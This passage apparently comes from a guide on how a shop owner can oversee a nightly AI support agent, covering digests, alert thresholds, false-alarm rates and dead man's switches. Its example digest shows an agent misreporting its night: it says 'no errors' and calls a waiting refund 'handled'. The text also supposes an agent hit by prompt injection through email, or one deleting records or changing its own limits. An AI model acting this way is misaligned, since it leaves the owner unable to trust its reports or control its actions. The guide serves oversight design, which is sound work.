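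When a check failed visibly, participants readily found the defect. They also seemed to look harder at the next task. Right after a visible failure, they caught 12 of 24 hidden defects, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, so this is weak evidence for showing problems before reassuring totals, so that the owner reads the totals more critically.

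### The parts of a digest and their order

The shop's owner may stop reading at any line, so the position of each item in the digest should depend on how much harm missing it could do. Similarly, many hospitals teach doctors who are handing over patients at the end of a shift to begin with how ill each patient is. The incoming doctor can also ask questions and repeat the plan back, but if the owner questions the agent, the answer is another self-report.

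Decisions that only the owner can make come first, so that requests are less likely to go stale among routine news. Each entry needs the question, the facts required to answer it, and what will happen if the owner doesn't reply. For the 120-euro refund, this means the amount, the customer's message, the order, and the date the request expires.

The digest then lists exceptions and assumptions, which help the reader catch errors in a run that looks reasonable at a glance. The program can use fixed rules to detect exceptions, such as a second refund on one order or a failed call. The agent has to report its own assumptions, for example that a customer who gave no order number meant the latest order. It can list only the assumptions it recognises, so a short list doesn't necessarily mean it made few. Two participants in Microsoft's third study suspected that something was missing when they saw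 few assumptions or none.

The third part lists irreversible actions individually, even ones that look ordinary, because a total can hide a harmful one. "Three refunds, 103 euros" could include a payment to the wrong customer, so the digest lists each refund with its own amount and link. Reading the digest promptly also helps, because a customer is more likely to return a mistaken refund the next day than after two weeks.

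The checks come next, with counts to guard against vague assurances such as "everything went smoothly". Each count needs a total beside it, as in "12 drafts for 13 messages". This part should also state what nobody has checked, such as whether the customers deserved their refunds. Otherwise the owner may treat a passed check the way the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did.

The fifth part covers what the agent did not do, which the program finds by subtraction. It guards against the omissions described in the previous section. Unfinished work that needs the owner's judgement also appears at the top as a decision, so this part can come late without hiding an emergency.

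Links to evidence belong beside the lines they support, with the full run record at the end. Without these links, the owner has to either trust a line or redo the work. As in HANSEL, a link should open at the right place, which for a refund would be a page showing the customer's message, the order and the payment side by side. The program should insert the links, since a model might invent one. If a claim has no evidence, the digest should print "no evidence" instead of leaving a blank. HANSEL describes a run in which the agent answered a question about a wheelchair-accessible bar from general knowledge, which an empty list of pages would have revealed immediately.

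### Length and repeated items

Most people can read 150 words in less than a minute, but checking takes far longer. At the HANSEL participants' average of 130 seconds per answer, the owner would need over half an hour to check 12 drafts and three refunds, and could check only four or five in ten minutes. Reading a draft about a delivery date should be quicker than checking a web search, but even at a minute each, 15 items would take more than the owner's ten minutes. The digest should therefore pick out a few items to check and let the owner open the rest.

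Grouping similar items shortens the text and makes the work less dull. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors described the work as boring and tedious, and one said it was "like a chore". They valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, and several wanted to group similar ones so that they could comment once on each group.

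OpenAI provides a sample instruction for a daily Codex briefing that groups code changes by area of work instead of listing each one. The shop could group routine replies the same way, for example as "5 drafts about delivery dates". It should list each refund separately, because every refund costs money.

An owner who sees only a group of replies can't tell whether one of them is wrong. Faas and colleagues note that the usefulness of a summary of grouped conversations depends on the accuracy of the method that produces it. The program can reduce the risk by sorting drafts with fixed rules and letting the owner open each group. It could also print one randomly chosen routine draft in full each day, beside the customer's message. This would expose only a few errors, but the agent would have no influence over which draft the owner saw.

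### A stable layout that shows changes

A digest should use the same headings in the same order every day, with a zero where there is nothing to report. The owner then learns where to look and can tell a day with no failed refunds from a digest that omits them. A model that writes the whole digest from scratch each night may change the layout, which is another reason to have a program assemble it.

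*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people overseeing an agent have to remember its goal, current state and earlier actions, and that current interfaces don't help them do this. A digest can reduce how much they have to remember by printing the previous night's figures beside the new ones. Three participants in Microsoft's first study similarly asked for a clearer view of what had changed when the agent revised its plan.

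Comparing each run only with the last one can hide a gradual change. If nightly refunds rose by 5% a night, no single digest would look alarming, but refunds would nearly double in two weeks. The program should also compare each night with a longer average, such as that of the previous four weeks, and list anything outside the usual range as an exception.

Unanswered decisions should stay at the top of the digest with their age, such as "waiting for 3 days". The digest can also report what happened after the owner's earlier answers. The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues kept doubting whether their comments had any effect on the assistant. A line such as "You approved the 120-euro refund on Wednesday, and the provider paid it at 09:10" would spare the shop's owner that doubt.

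### How often to send it

An agent that started a new run for each email could produce 13 reports on a night like Tuesday. At that rate, it would produce 182 reports over the owner's two-week holiday, instead of 14 digests.

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 smartphone users in India to receive their notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day, or not at all. The experiment lasted two weeks and followed a week of normal notifications for everyone. People who received three batches a day felt more attentive, less stressed and more in control of their phones than those who received notifications as usual. Those who received none had few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something.

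These findings support sending one digest instead of a message for each event, and they suggest that hiding the agent's activity altogether could make an owner uneasy. They support little beyond that. Fitz and colleagues asked participants how they felt but did not test whether they handled the messages better. Participants could also open an app whenever they wanted to check for something urgent. Their notifications came from friends, news and calendars throughout the day, whereas the shop's owner would receive a single work report.

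How often to send a digest depends on how soon the owner needs to act. The shop's agent works only at night, so an afternoon digest would add nothing. With a weekly digest, the customer asking for 120 euros might wait seven days, and a mistake repeated every night could recur six times before the owner read about it. Anything that can't wait until 07:30 needs an alert.

Nobody appears to have published a long-term trial of digests about an agent's actions, so it is unknown which digests people still read carefully after a year. The three-month study of tutors comes closest, but the tutors read conversations rather than digests. *Omakase* (2026) reports an eight-week trial that tracked what 28 people did with 383 emails, but the emails recommended scientific papers, so there were no refunds or drafts to check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu,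 2026) notes that research is only beginning to explore how people oversee AI in real settings.

### Whether to report quiet runs

Codex puts runs with findings in an inbox called Triage and automatically archives the rest. Users can change the filter to see every run. Archiving runs without findings suits an agent that looks for rare events. An agent that checks a website every 15 minutes runs 96 times a day, and a user would easily miss one message reporting a change among 95 saying "no change".

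The drawback is that the model often decides what counts as a finding. OpenAI advises users of one kind of Codex automation to describe in the instruction how the agent should decide whether it has anything important to report. If the shop's agent treated a second refund on the same order as routine, it might archive the run, and the owner would see the same empty inbox as on a night without customers. A missing report could also mean that the agent had crashed.

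Reporting every run removes this ambiguity. It gives the owner more to read, but a quiet night needs only one line: "02:00 to 02:03, completed. 0 messages, 0 refunds, 0 decisions." For an agent that runs 96 times a day, a single line can cover all the runs by giving the number of completed runs, failed runs and findings. The shop should account for every run because its agent spends money. For a task that only reads and isn't urgent, Codex's approach is reasonable as long as the owner occasionally looks through the archive.

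### Two digests of the same night

On the Tuesday described at the start, the agent received 13 messages, saved 12 drafts and issued three refunds. If the model writes the digest freely, the owner might receive this:

> Good morning! Last night was busy, but everything went smoothly. I went through the support mailbox, looked up the relevant orders and replied to customers about deliveries, invoices and damaged items. Three customers received refunds in line with your policy, and I checked each order carefully before acting. One customer asked for a larger refund, which I handled with a friendly holding reply. Another was unhappy with a lamp, and I have noted the feedback. All messages have been processed and there were no errors. Have a great day!

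A program could assemble the following digest from the run record, the mailbox and the payment provider's data. The agent would supply only the assumption. The words in parentheses are links.

> Tuesday, run from 02:00 to 02:20, completed
>
> DECISIONS (2)
> - Lamp overheated and scorched a table. Warn other buyers? No reply drafted. (Message, buyers)
> - 120-euro refund request, above your limit. Holding reply drafted. Expires Friday as a refusal. (Message, order)
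>
> EXCEPTIONS AND ASSUMPTIONS (2)
> - 35-euro refund: this order had another refund on Sunday. (Both refunds)
> - 50-euro refund: customer named no order. Agent assumed the latest. Unchecked. (Message, order)
>
> CANNOT UNDO (3)
> - Refunds of 18, 35 and 50 euros. Total 103, Monday 60. (Payments)
>
> CHECKED AT 07:25
> - Mailbox: 13 messages, all opened. 12 drafts, none sent.
> - Payment provider: 3 refunds paid.
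> - Not checked: whether customers deserved them.
>
> NOT DONE
> - 1 message without a draft (lamp).
> - 12 drafts unsent: 5 delivery, 3 invoices, 3 refunds, 1 holding reply. (Drafts, full record)

The first digest is pleasant to read but only partly true. All 12 replies are still unsent drafts. "Handled" suggests the 120-euro request needs no further attention, but it is waiting for the owner. The description of the lamp leaves out the burnt table and comes near the end, where a hurried reader may miss it. The second digest puts the request and the burnt table first.

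The revised digest replaces the agent's account of how it worked with two specific doubts about refunds. "I checked each order carefully" is the kind of reasonable-sounding description that led Microsoft's participants to accept wrong answers, and it gives the owner nothing to open and check. Instead of "No errors", the digest now lists what the program compared, which system it compared it with, and when. It also includes the one question that the comparison can't settle.

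The second digest is slightly longer and much less friendly, but an owner who reads only its top half still learns about the lamp, the waiting customer and the order with two refunds. The second refund may be right, since a customer who bought two mugs may have received both broken, and the owner can check by opening the two refunds. Some owners might prefer the first digest, and nobody has tested whether the second one's layout helps people catch more mistakes.

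## Deciding what should interrupt a person at once

The revised digest puts the scorched table at the top, but the owner reads it more than five hours after the agent found the message. An alert could have rung the owner's phone at 02:10. Whether to send one depends on how likely the danger is to be real, how much worse things could get by 07:30, and how disruptive it would be to wake someone.

### The interruption rule

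An alert is worth sending when

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the problem is real, H is the extra harm if the owner learns of it only from the next digest, and C is the harm done by interrupting. Suppose a warning sign means a 5% chance that the shop will lose 400 euros by morning. Telling the owner at once is worth 0.05 × 400 = 20 euros. If the owner would value avoiding an interruption at 5 euros by day and 30 euros at night, the software should send the alert by day but leave it for the digest at night. To justify waking the owner, the probability would have to exceed 30 / 400, or 7.5%.

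H includes only harm that the owner could still prevent. Waking the owner at 02:15 doesn't recover a mistaken refund that went out at 02:10. Caps also reduce H. If the shop can refund no more than 200 euros a night, a suspected refund fault justifies a night call only if it has at least a 15% chance of being real.

The rule goes back to *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, Microsoft Research, 1999), which subtracts the expected cost of interrupting someone from the expected value of telling them now. In its simplest version, harm grows at a steady rate, so an alert is worth the expected loss per hour times the hours until the person would have looked anyway. If a fault costs the shop an expected 12 euros an hour, an alert is worth 64 euros at 02:10 but only 6 euros at 07:00, half an hour before the digest.

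These quantities are hard to estimate. To estimate the cost of interrupting, Horvitz and colleagues designed a model that inferred what a person was doing from their calendar, their computer activity and the sounds in their office. For urgency, they trained a classifier on about 1,500 emails, using features such as the sender and phrases like "as soon as possible". Its scores for 200 emails had a correlation of 0.9 with scores given by one of the researchers, which is encouraging but comes from a single person testing their own system. The shop's owner can use rougher estimates, setting one price for a day call and another for a night call, and guessing how much each kind of event could cost by morning.

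Such guesses stop being useful in the case of the lamp. If a fire in a customer's home would do 50,000 euros of damage, waking the owner is worthwhile as soon as an earlier warning has more than a 0.06% chance of preventing one. But nobody at the shop can tell whether the chance is 0.06% or 0.6%, and money is a poor measure of injury. The owner can instead decide in advance that any report of fire, smoke or injury will ring the phone.

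### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that one run in 500 is harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Over 100,000 runs, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless runs | 1,996 | 97,804 | 99,800 |

The share of alerts that are real is

180 / (180 + 1,996) ≈ 0.08

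About 8% of the alerts are real, although the detector classifies about 98% of runs correctly. Harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by 499 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless runs produces more false alerts than there are harmful runs. A company with 100 runs a day would get about two false alerts a day and a real one every five or six days. The shop, with one run a night, would get a false alert about every 50 nights and a real one about every year and a half.

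Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues credit Stefan Axelsson with formalising it for computer security and consider it a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later (*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, 2026). For half the alerts in the example above to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.18% of harmless runs, one eleventh of its present rate.

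An alert that is probably false can still be worth sending. If it has an 8.3% chance of being real and 400 euros are at stake, it is worth 33 euros on average, slightly more than a night call costs. But if only one run in 1,000 were harmful, 4.3% of alerts would be real. Each would then be worth 17 euros on average, less than the call costs, so all of them should wait for the digest. An owner whose agent has never done serious damage can't know whether the chance is 8.3% or 4.3%.

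### How people respond to unreliable alarms

These sums assume that the owner responds to every alert. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested this assumption in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* with 138 students, who worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true, so they ignored many of the less reliable ones. The other 10% responded to all of them or none.

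If the same pattern held at 8% reliability, the owner would respond to about one alert in 12. Even with a detector that catches 90% of harmful runs, the owner would then respond to only about 7% of those runs. This shows how a sensitive detector can provide very little protection, although the estimate extrapolates from a laboratory task to a shop, and to a reliability well below the lowest that Bliss and colleagues tested.

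People do better when they have to examine every alarm. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), participants from a university judged 50 simulated security alarms about suspicious logins. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The median participant in each group caught about 85% of the true alarms, and detection did not differ significantly between the groups.

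False alarms still made participants slower and less precise. In the group with fewer false alarms, a median of 80% of the alarms that participants passed on for investigation were true, compared with 33% in the group with more. The group with more false alarms also took about 40% longer, and one of its participants reported escalating many doubtful cases to avoid missing a threat.

Unlike the students in the 1995 experiment, the participants judging logins had no other work to do and had enough information to check each alarm. An owner who opens an alert may therefore recognise a real problem even if most alerts are false. The greater danger is that the owner stops opening them. The login experiment lasted an hour, which is too short to show how people treat alerts after months of false ones.

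### Alerts in a security team

Security teams have long had to decide which alerts need immediate attention. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts recorded at a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though software handled some of them automatically from 2020 on. Only 0.01% of the 115 million alerts were connected to a successful attack, and the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in that period. The centre's network is unusually open, so these figures may not apply to other organisations.

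In 49% of the alerts, which the researchers call benign triggers, the detector was correct but the event had a legitimate explanation. The shop would get one if refunds doubled because of a bad batch of mugs the owner already knew about. A more accurate detector wouldn't prevent that alert, so the owner needs a way to tell the software that the mugs explain the refunds until Friday.

Hospitals report less extreme but still high rates. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) report in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* that fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care call for treatment. They also caution that nobody knows whether removing useless alarms would make staff respond better to the rest. The case for fewer alerts therefore rests partly on the time that useless ones waste, which is easier to measure.

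### What should trigger an alert

An agent can't report mistakes that it doesn't recognise, and a hostile email might persuade it to raise no alarm or to ring the owner every ten minutes. Software outside the agent should therefore detect whatever it can from the run record and the shop's accounts. For the shop's nightly run, the triggers could work like this:

| Trigger | How the software detects it | What it does at once | How the owner hears |
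|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly refund cap reached | The payment tool's own count | Refuses further refunds | Digest |
| Attempt to delete order records or change the limits | A tool call in the run record | Refuses the call and ends the run | Digest, or phone if the action went through |
| Three blocks in a row | The automated reviewer's log | Withdraws the refund tool | Digest |
| Unusual volume or spending | Comparison with the previous four weeks | Pauses refunds | Digest |
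| A question only the owner can answer | A list of danger words, or a request from the agent | Sets that customer's case aside | Phone if somebody may get hurt, otherwise digest |

Few of these events make the phone ring at night because the software contains most of them first. Once it has paused refunds, little more can go wrong before morning, so H is close to zero. If the shop ran its agent for every email during the day, several of these events would justify a message, since customers would be waiting and an interruption would cost only 5 euros.

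The table treats a refused deletion differently from a successful one. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules for detecting network attacks, found that rules that didn't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones caused security analysts significantly more work. If an agent tries to delete order records at 02:10 and is refused, the owner should still hear about it, but the news can wait until 07:30 because no records were lost.

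Alert limits for unusual volume should adjust to the circumstances. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, a study in two intensive care units, names alarm limits that don't fit the patient's current condition as the main cause of false alarms. For the shop, refunds per message would be a better measure than refunds per night, because seven refunds on a night with 31 messages is about the same rate as three on a night with 13.

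The agent's own request for help is most useful when spotting a danger depends on understanding what a text means. A list of words such as "fire", "smoke" and "burn" would flag a customer whose new candle burns beautifully and might miss one whose lamp "went brown and smelled awful". A language model can usually tell these apart. The agent can have a tool for requesting help that it may use twice a night, and each request must quote the customer's message. The software checks that the quotation is in the message and sends requests beyond the limit to the digest. The tool lets the agent add an alert but not cancel one.

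None of these triggers works if the agent never starts, which takes a separate alarm for missing signals.

### Severity levels and delays

Three levels are enough for the shop. An urgent alert rings even when the phone is on silent. An ordinary alert appears on the screen without a sound, for matters that can wait until the owner picks up the phone but not until the next digest. Everything else goes into the digest. Software should set the level by fixed rules, because an agent that could choose it might mark every angry customer's message as urgent.

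Urgent alerts should have their own ringtone instead of arriving as email, so that the owner can tell them apart from other messages. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) observed office workers and found that only about a quarter of email notifications made them switch to their email at once. The workers mostly used notifications to stay aware of what had come in.

An ordinary alert can also wait for a better moment. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (2005), Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied "bounded deferral", in which software holds an alert until the person is free or a time limit runs out. In logs from 113 Microsoft employees, busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average. For two employees, the researchers calculated that a four-minute limit would have reduced the number of email alerts arriving at busy moments in a working week from 20 to four for one and from 80 to none for the other.

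The prototype that followed let users set a different maximum delay for alerts of low, medium and high urgency. For the shop, an ordinary daytime alert could wait up to 30 minutes while the owner serves a customer. Delaying an alert by a few minutes doesn't help when the owner is asleep for eight hours, so at night the software must either ring immediately or wait until morning.

### Merging duplicates

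One fault can set off the same alert many times. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) describes a phone app that listens for signs of distress and alerts the user's friends. In 57 hours of one volunteer's recordings, it would have sent them 304 false alarms. Treating alarms that followed one another within 30 minutes as a single event reduced the count to 20, and extending the window to an hour reduced it to 18.

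Merging messages can also make an interruption worthwhile. Horvitz and colleagues added up the values of several messages and compared the total with the cost of one interruption. If messages about three unrelated problems are worth 12 euros each, none justifies a 30-euro night call alone, but together they are worth 36 euros. The combined call costs somewhat more because the owner needs a little longer to read about three problems. The sum overstates the value if the messages concern the same thing.

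The software should merge alerts only if they share a cause and an object, such as repeated failures of the same refund. Otherwise, a person could miss a report of a burnt table because it was merged into an open alert about refunds. If a merged problem becomes more serious, such as when a second customer reports an overheated lamp, the software should interrupt the person again.

### When the owner doesn't answer

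An urgent alert can reach a phone without being read, so the owner should have to acknowledge it. The software should then stop repeating it unless something changes. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a robot that works this way while watching over older people at home. If it detects that someone is lying down, it starts a 60-second safety check. The person can end the check by saying "okay", and the robot won't start another for lying down until they get up. If the person doesn't answer, the robot enters emergency mode, so it may treat someone who is asleep as an emergency.

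The shop has the same problem, since an owner who doesn't answer at 02:10 is probably asleep. The software could ring again after 10 minutes and call a second person after 20. That person needs to have agreed to take night calls and to have access to the message and permission to act on it, since a friend who can only keep ringing the owner's phone adds little. For a one-person shop, it makes sense to escalate only the few alerts that concern somebody's safety.

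While the agent waits for an answer, it sets aside the affected customer's case and continues with the others. The software keeps the protections it has already put in place, so refunds stay paused and the lamp stays off sale. If nobody answers by 07:30, the question moves to the top of the digest.

### An alert that the owner can act on from a phone

Someone who has just woken up won't open a laptop to find out what "Anomaly detected in run 212" means. The experiment on suspicious logins cites earlier studies in which people who couldn't verify an alarm tended to obey every alarm or ignore them all. An alert therefore needs the evidence as well as the problem, and it has to fit on one screen. For the lamp, it could look like this, with links in parentheses:

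At 02:09, the supervisor gets an urgent alert that a lamp has overheated. A customer writes that it "got so hot it scorched the table", and the alert includes the message and photo. Another 46 customers own this lamp, and nobody has warned them. The agent took the lamp off sale at 02:08. The supervisor can read the prepared warning and then send it to all 46, or leave it until the 07:30 digest. If the supervisor doesn't answer, the lamp stays off sale and no warning goes out. The supervisor's phone rings again at 02:19, and the deputy's phone rings at 02:29.

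The customer's own words let the owner judge the danger without relying on the agent's interpretation. The number of other buyers, which the software takes from the order database, shows why the matter may be urgent. The fourth line keeps the owner from repeating a step the agent has already taken. After reading the last two lines, the owner can go back to sleep knowing what will happen.

Tapping the first choice opens the warning so the owner can read it, and a second tap sends it. With only one tap, a sleepy owner could email 46 people by mistake. The alert also leaves out the customer's name and address, since other people may see the phone's screen.

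### Trading missed alarms against false ones

A stricter detector raises fewer false alerts but misses more harmful runs. Suppose the detector from the earlier calculation also has a strict setting that catches 60% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones.

| Per 100,000 runs | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught | 180 | 120 |
| Harmful runs missed | 20 | 80 |
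| False alerts | 1,996 | 200 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 38% |

The strict setting misses 60 more harmful runs than the sensitive one, which cost 24,000 euros at 400 euros each. It also avoids about 1,800 false alerts, which would cost 9,000 euros by day or 54,000 at night. The owner should therefore use the sensitive setting by day and the strict one at night, and leave weaker suspicions for the digest. This calculation favours the sensitive setting too much, because it doesn't include how false alerts make the owner less likely to respond to real ones.

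An owner who can't quantify missed harm can start from the number of false alerts they will tolerate. *Evidence of Absence* (2026), a paper on warning drivers about hidden hazards, sets a limit on false alarms first and then catches as many hazards as that limit allows. The limit should be a number per hour or per night, because a system that checks often can give many false alerts even at a low false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, the paper's system gave 58 false alarms per hour of safe driving, though this figure is very rough because it comes from only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings. For the shop, a tolerable limit might be one false night call every three months.

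A better detector can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked security alerts by combining their severity with four other signs, such as how rare an alert was and how many different kinds occurred on the same machine at about the same time. Across eight datasets, a true alert ranked above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone. Most of the datasets came from test networks rather than working companies.

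The shop could combine weak signs in the same way. A first-time customer, a refund just under 50 euros and a second refund on an order are each fairly ordinary. If all three occurred together, the shop would have good reason to hold the refund and list it first among the exceptions.

A short delay prevents another kind of false alarm, the kind set off by a problem that soon clears on its own. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms from pulse and blood-oxygen monitors, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. The shop's software could similarly wait a few minutes before reporting that the mail server is unreachable. A delay makes no sense for an event that won't clear on its own, such as a deleted record.

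### Tuning from past alerts

To improve the triggers, the owner needs a record of what each alert led to. Klopfenstein and colleagues count a hospital alarm as actionable only if staff treated the patient within a certain time. Looking in on the patient or adjusting the alarm limits doesn't count. The shop can similarly count a night call as useful only if the owner did something that couldn't have waited until 07:30. The owner can record the answer with one tap in the morning.

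A few false alerts prove little. If 8.3% of alerts are real, the chance that ten in a row are all false is

0.917^10 ≈ 0.42

An owner whose rule was to switch off the detector after ten false alerts would therefore switch it off 42% of the time, even if it worked as designed. At the shop, ten alerts would take more than a year to arrive. It is quicker to test a new limit on old run records by counting the calls it would have triggered.

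The record of past alerts doesn't include problems that should have triggered an alert but didn't. The owner has to look for these in old digests and customer complaints, and can then use them, along with the false alerts, to test new limits.

The easiest way to silence a false alert is to add an exception, but exceptions tend to stay in place. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force after three years, and they lasted just as long when the rule was the collection's only one for detecting a particular technique. Some may have lasted because they were right, but the rules included no date or condition for reviewing them.

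After a false alarm about a candle that "burns beautifully", the shop's owner might tell the software to ignore "burn" in any message about candles. That exception would also block the alert if a customer wrote that a burning candle had set fire to a curtain. A safer exception would ignore only the phrase "burns beautifully", include a written reason, and expire after three months unless the owner renews it.

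## Noticing that an agent has gone silent

An agent that has stopped can't report that it has stopped. If the shop's agent crashes at 02:01, it won't write a digest or ring the owner's phone, and an owner who is away hiking could mistake the silence for a quiet week. The owner can't rely on an error message either, because a crashed program may never send one and a program that never started won't send one.

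### Five reasons for hearing nothing

At the shop, each cause of silence would leave different traces. The software that launches the agent sends the signals in the table, one before the run and one after it.

| What happened | Start signal | End signal | What the owner would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run never started | No | No | No drafts and no run record |
| The run hangs | Yes | No | Perhaps some drafts, and a program that is still going |
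| The run crashed | Yes | No | Perhaps some drafts, and no program |
| The run finished but the digest didn't arrive | Yes | Yes | Drafts in the folder, nothing in the inbox |
| The run ended normally without doing the work | Yes | Yes | No drafts, and a status of "succeeded" |

Schedulers sometimes skip a run. According to a reply in *No assurance on scheduled jobs?*, an older thread on GitHub's community forum, scheduled jobs are usually delayed by 3 to 10 minutes, but after a very long delay a job may not run that day at all.

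Anthropic documents several other reasons why Claude Code's scheduled tasks can go silent. If the owner's GitHub connection has expired when a run is due, Claude Code skips runs for up to 72 hours and resumes automatically once the owner reconnects. After 72 hours it turns the task off, and the owner has to reconnect and switch the task back on. If the connection expired at the start of a two-week holiday, a nightly task would skip about three runs and stay off for the rest of the holiday. Claude Code also rejects runs once the owner's subscription reaches its usage limit, unless the account can pay for extra usage.

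A hung run has started but makes no progress. *GitHub Actions Timeout*, by the programmer leimao, describes a daily web crawler on GitHub Actions, which runs programs on GitHub's servers. When the target website changed the pattern of its addresses, the crawler went into an endless loop, and GitHub stopped it only at the default limit of six hours. Leimao's scheduled jobs, which together had needed no more than 15 minutes, now used about 600 minutes a day, enough to exhaust the monthly allowance of 3,000 free minutes in five days. Leimao learned of the problem from GitHub's emails about the allowance. A run that halts at a confirmation prompt looks much the same from outside, though it costs less.

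Agents often crash because something outside them changes. Willison (2026), in *9th August 2026*, describes a GitHub Actions job that used a language model to summarise the folders of a code repository. The job failed because GitHub had shut down the model service it called. Willison switched to an OpenAI key with a monthly spending limit, which keeps the bill small but could also stop the job.

The fourth row of the table needs a separate check. The shop's run ends at 02:20 and the digest goes out at 07:30, so an end signal can't show whether the mail provider delivered the digest, rejected it, or filed it as spam. A program with read-only access to the owner's inbox could look for the digest at 07:35 and send a text message if it isn't there.

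### Runs that succeed and do nothing

In the last row, every signal looks normal. In Claude Code's run history, success means only that the session ended without a reported failure, even if network requests were blocked or tools were missing. A failed run's row ends with "Error" and a cancelled run's with "Cancelled", while a successful run's row has neither word. If the shop's agent lost its connection to the mailbox, it could write that it was unable to read any messages, end normally, and leave a row that looks the same as any other night's.

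The label can also mislead when a run succeeds, because it changes to "Cancelled" if the owner archives the session to tidy up.

A user can ask Claude Code why a nightly task did nothing, and Claude then reads the run's log and explains any tool errors or refused permissions. But the user has to suspect a problem before asking.

Some agents stay silent by design. GitHub describes an agent called Architecture Guardian that checks a code repository for structural faults on a schedule and reports only when it finds something new. In one run, network rules blocked three of its eight requests, but the run still counted as successful and the agent found nothing to report. Without a message, a developer can't tell whether the agent checked everything and found the code sound or couldn't reach something it needed. A line giving the number of blocked requests would have shown the difference.

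### How a dead man's switch works

A dead man's switch for the agent needs an outside service that waits for its signals. Healthchecks' *Configuring Checks*, from the manual of an open-source monitoring tool, defines two settings for a job that runs at regular intervals. The period is the expected time between signals, and "grace time" is the tool's name for the grace period. For the shop, the switch could work like this:

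1. The owner tells the outside service to expect a run every night at 02:00 and sets a grace time of 70 minutes.
2. At 02:00, the software that launches the agent sends a start signal, before the model does anything.
3. When the run has ended, the same software checks the result and sends a success signal. The model sends neither signal, because it could report success after a failure.
4. If no success signal has arrived by 03:10, the service sends the alarm.

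UGA PD Healthchecks, a copy of the tool at a university police department, gives each check one of five states. A check is "Up" if the last success signal arrived on time, "Late" when a signal is overdue, and "Down" once the grace time has also run out. The tool sends an alert when a check changes to "Down". A check is "New" until it receives its first signal, and it would stay "New" if the owner mistyped the address for the signals, so the owner should confirm after the first night that it has turned "Up". "Paused" prevents alerts about a problem that somebody is already fixing, but the owner has to remember to end the pause.

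If the agent's software sends start signals, the grace time is also the longest allowed gap between start and success, so one setting has to cover both late starts and long runs. The owner could add a second check for the start signal alone. With a grace time of 15 minutes, that check would alert the owner at 02:15 if a run had not started.

In Germany, clocks jump from 02:00 to 03:00 on the last Sunday in March, and some schedulers skip a 02:00 job that night. When the clocks go back in October, the hour from 02:00 to 03:00 occurs twice, and some schedulers run the job twice. A German shop can avoid both problems by starting the job at 01:30 or 04:00.

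### Why the alarm must not depend on the agent's platform

*The Agent Never Ran. Neither Did Its Alarm* (Bartak, 2026) is a first-hand account of an alarm that failed together with its agent when the GitHub Actions budget ran out on 31 August 2026. Bartak wants his company's group of agents to detect work that never starts instead of reporting only on runs that finish. He proposes a process for digests with deadlines, retry limits, a record of deliveries and a fallback, but still considers a human owner necessary.

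A budget causes this kind of failure when the owner has set it to stop usage at the spending limit. GitHub offers this setting. Without it, GitHub sends an email and the spending continues. GitHub can also send alerts at 75%, 90% and 100% of a budget. The 75% alert is the most useful here because it arrives while the agent and its alarm still work. According to GitHub, an account without a valid payment method can also lose service once it has used its allowance, so an expired card could silence an agent that has never gone over budget.

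An alarm on a shared platform can also go off when nothing is wrong. *Repo Regrets and My Fortunate Dead-Man's Switch* (Goldsmith, 2026) describes a daily newsletter that goes out at 20:30 UTC. A GitHub Actions job was scheduled for 22:15 to check whether a newsletter issue had appeared in the last three hours. The job normally started 20 to 30 minutes late, but on three consecutive days from 26 August it was late by 5 hours 2 minutes, 7 hours 51 minutes, and 5 hours 27 minutes. The newsletter had gone out on time each day, but it was more than three hours old by the time the job ran, so the check failed.

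Goldsmith recommends two repairs. The check should test whether an issue has appeared since 20:30 on the scheduled day, which works as well at 06:06 as at 22:15. It should also run on a separate scheduler, such as a small rented server for about five dollars. His job now also measures its own delay, so it can report that the scheduler was late instead of reporting a missing newsletter.

Platform failures can last a whole night. Surfing Complexity's *GitHub has another tough day* (2026) describes how GitHub Actions was degraded for about nine hours on 6 August after a routine update to one of its internal services. A failure of that length starting at midnight would last through the shop's run, an alarm at 03:10 and the digest at 07:30.

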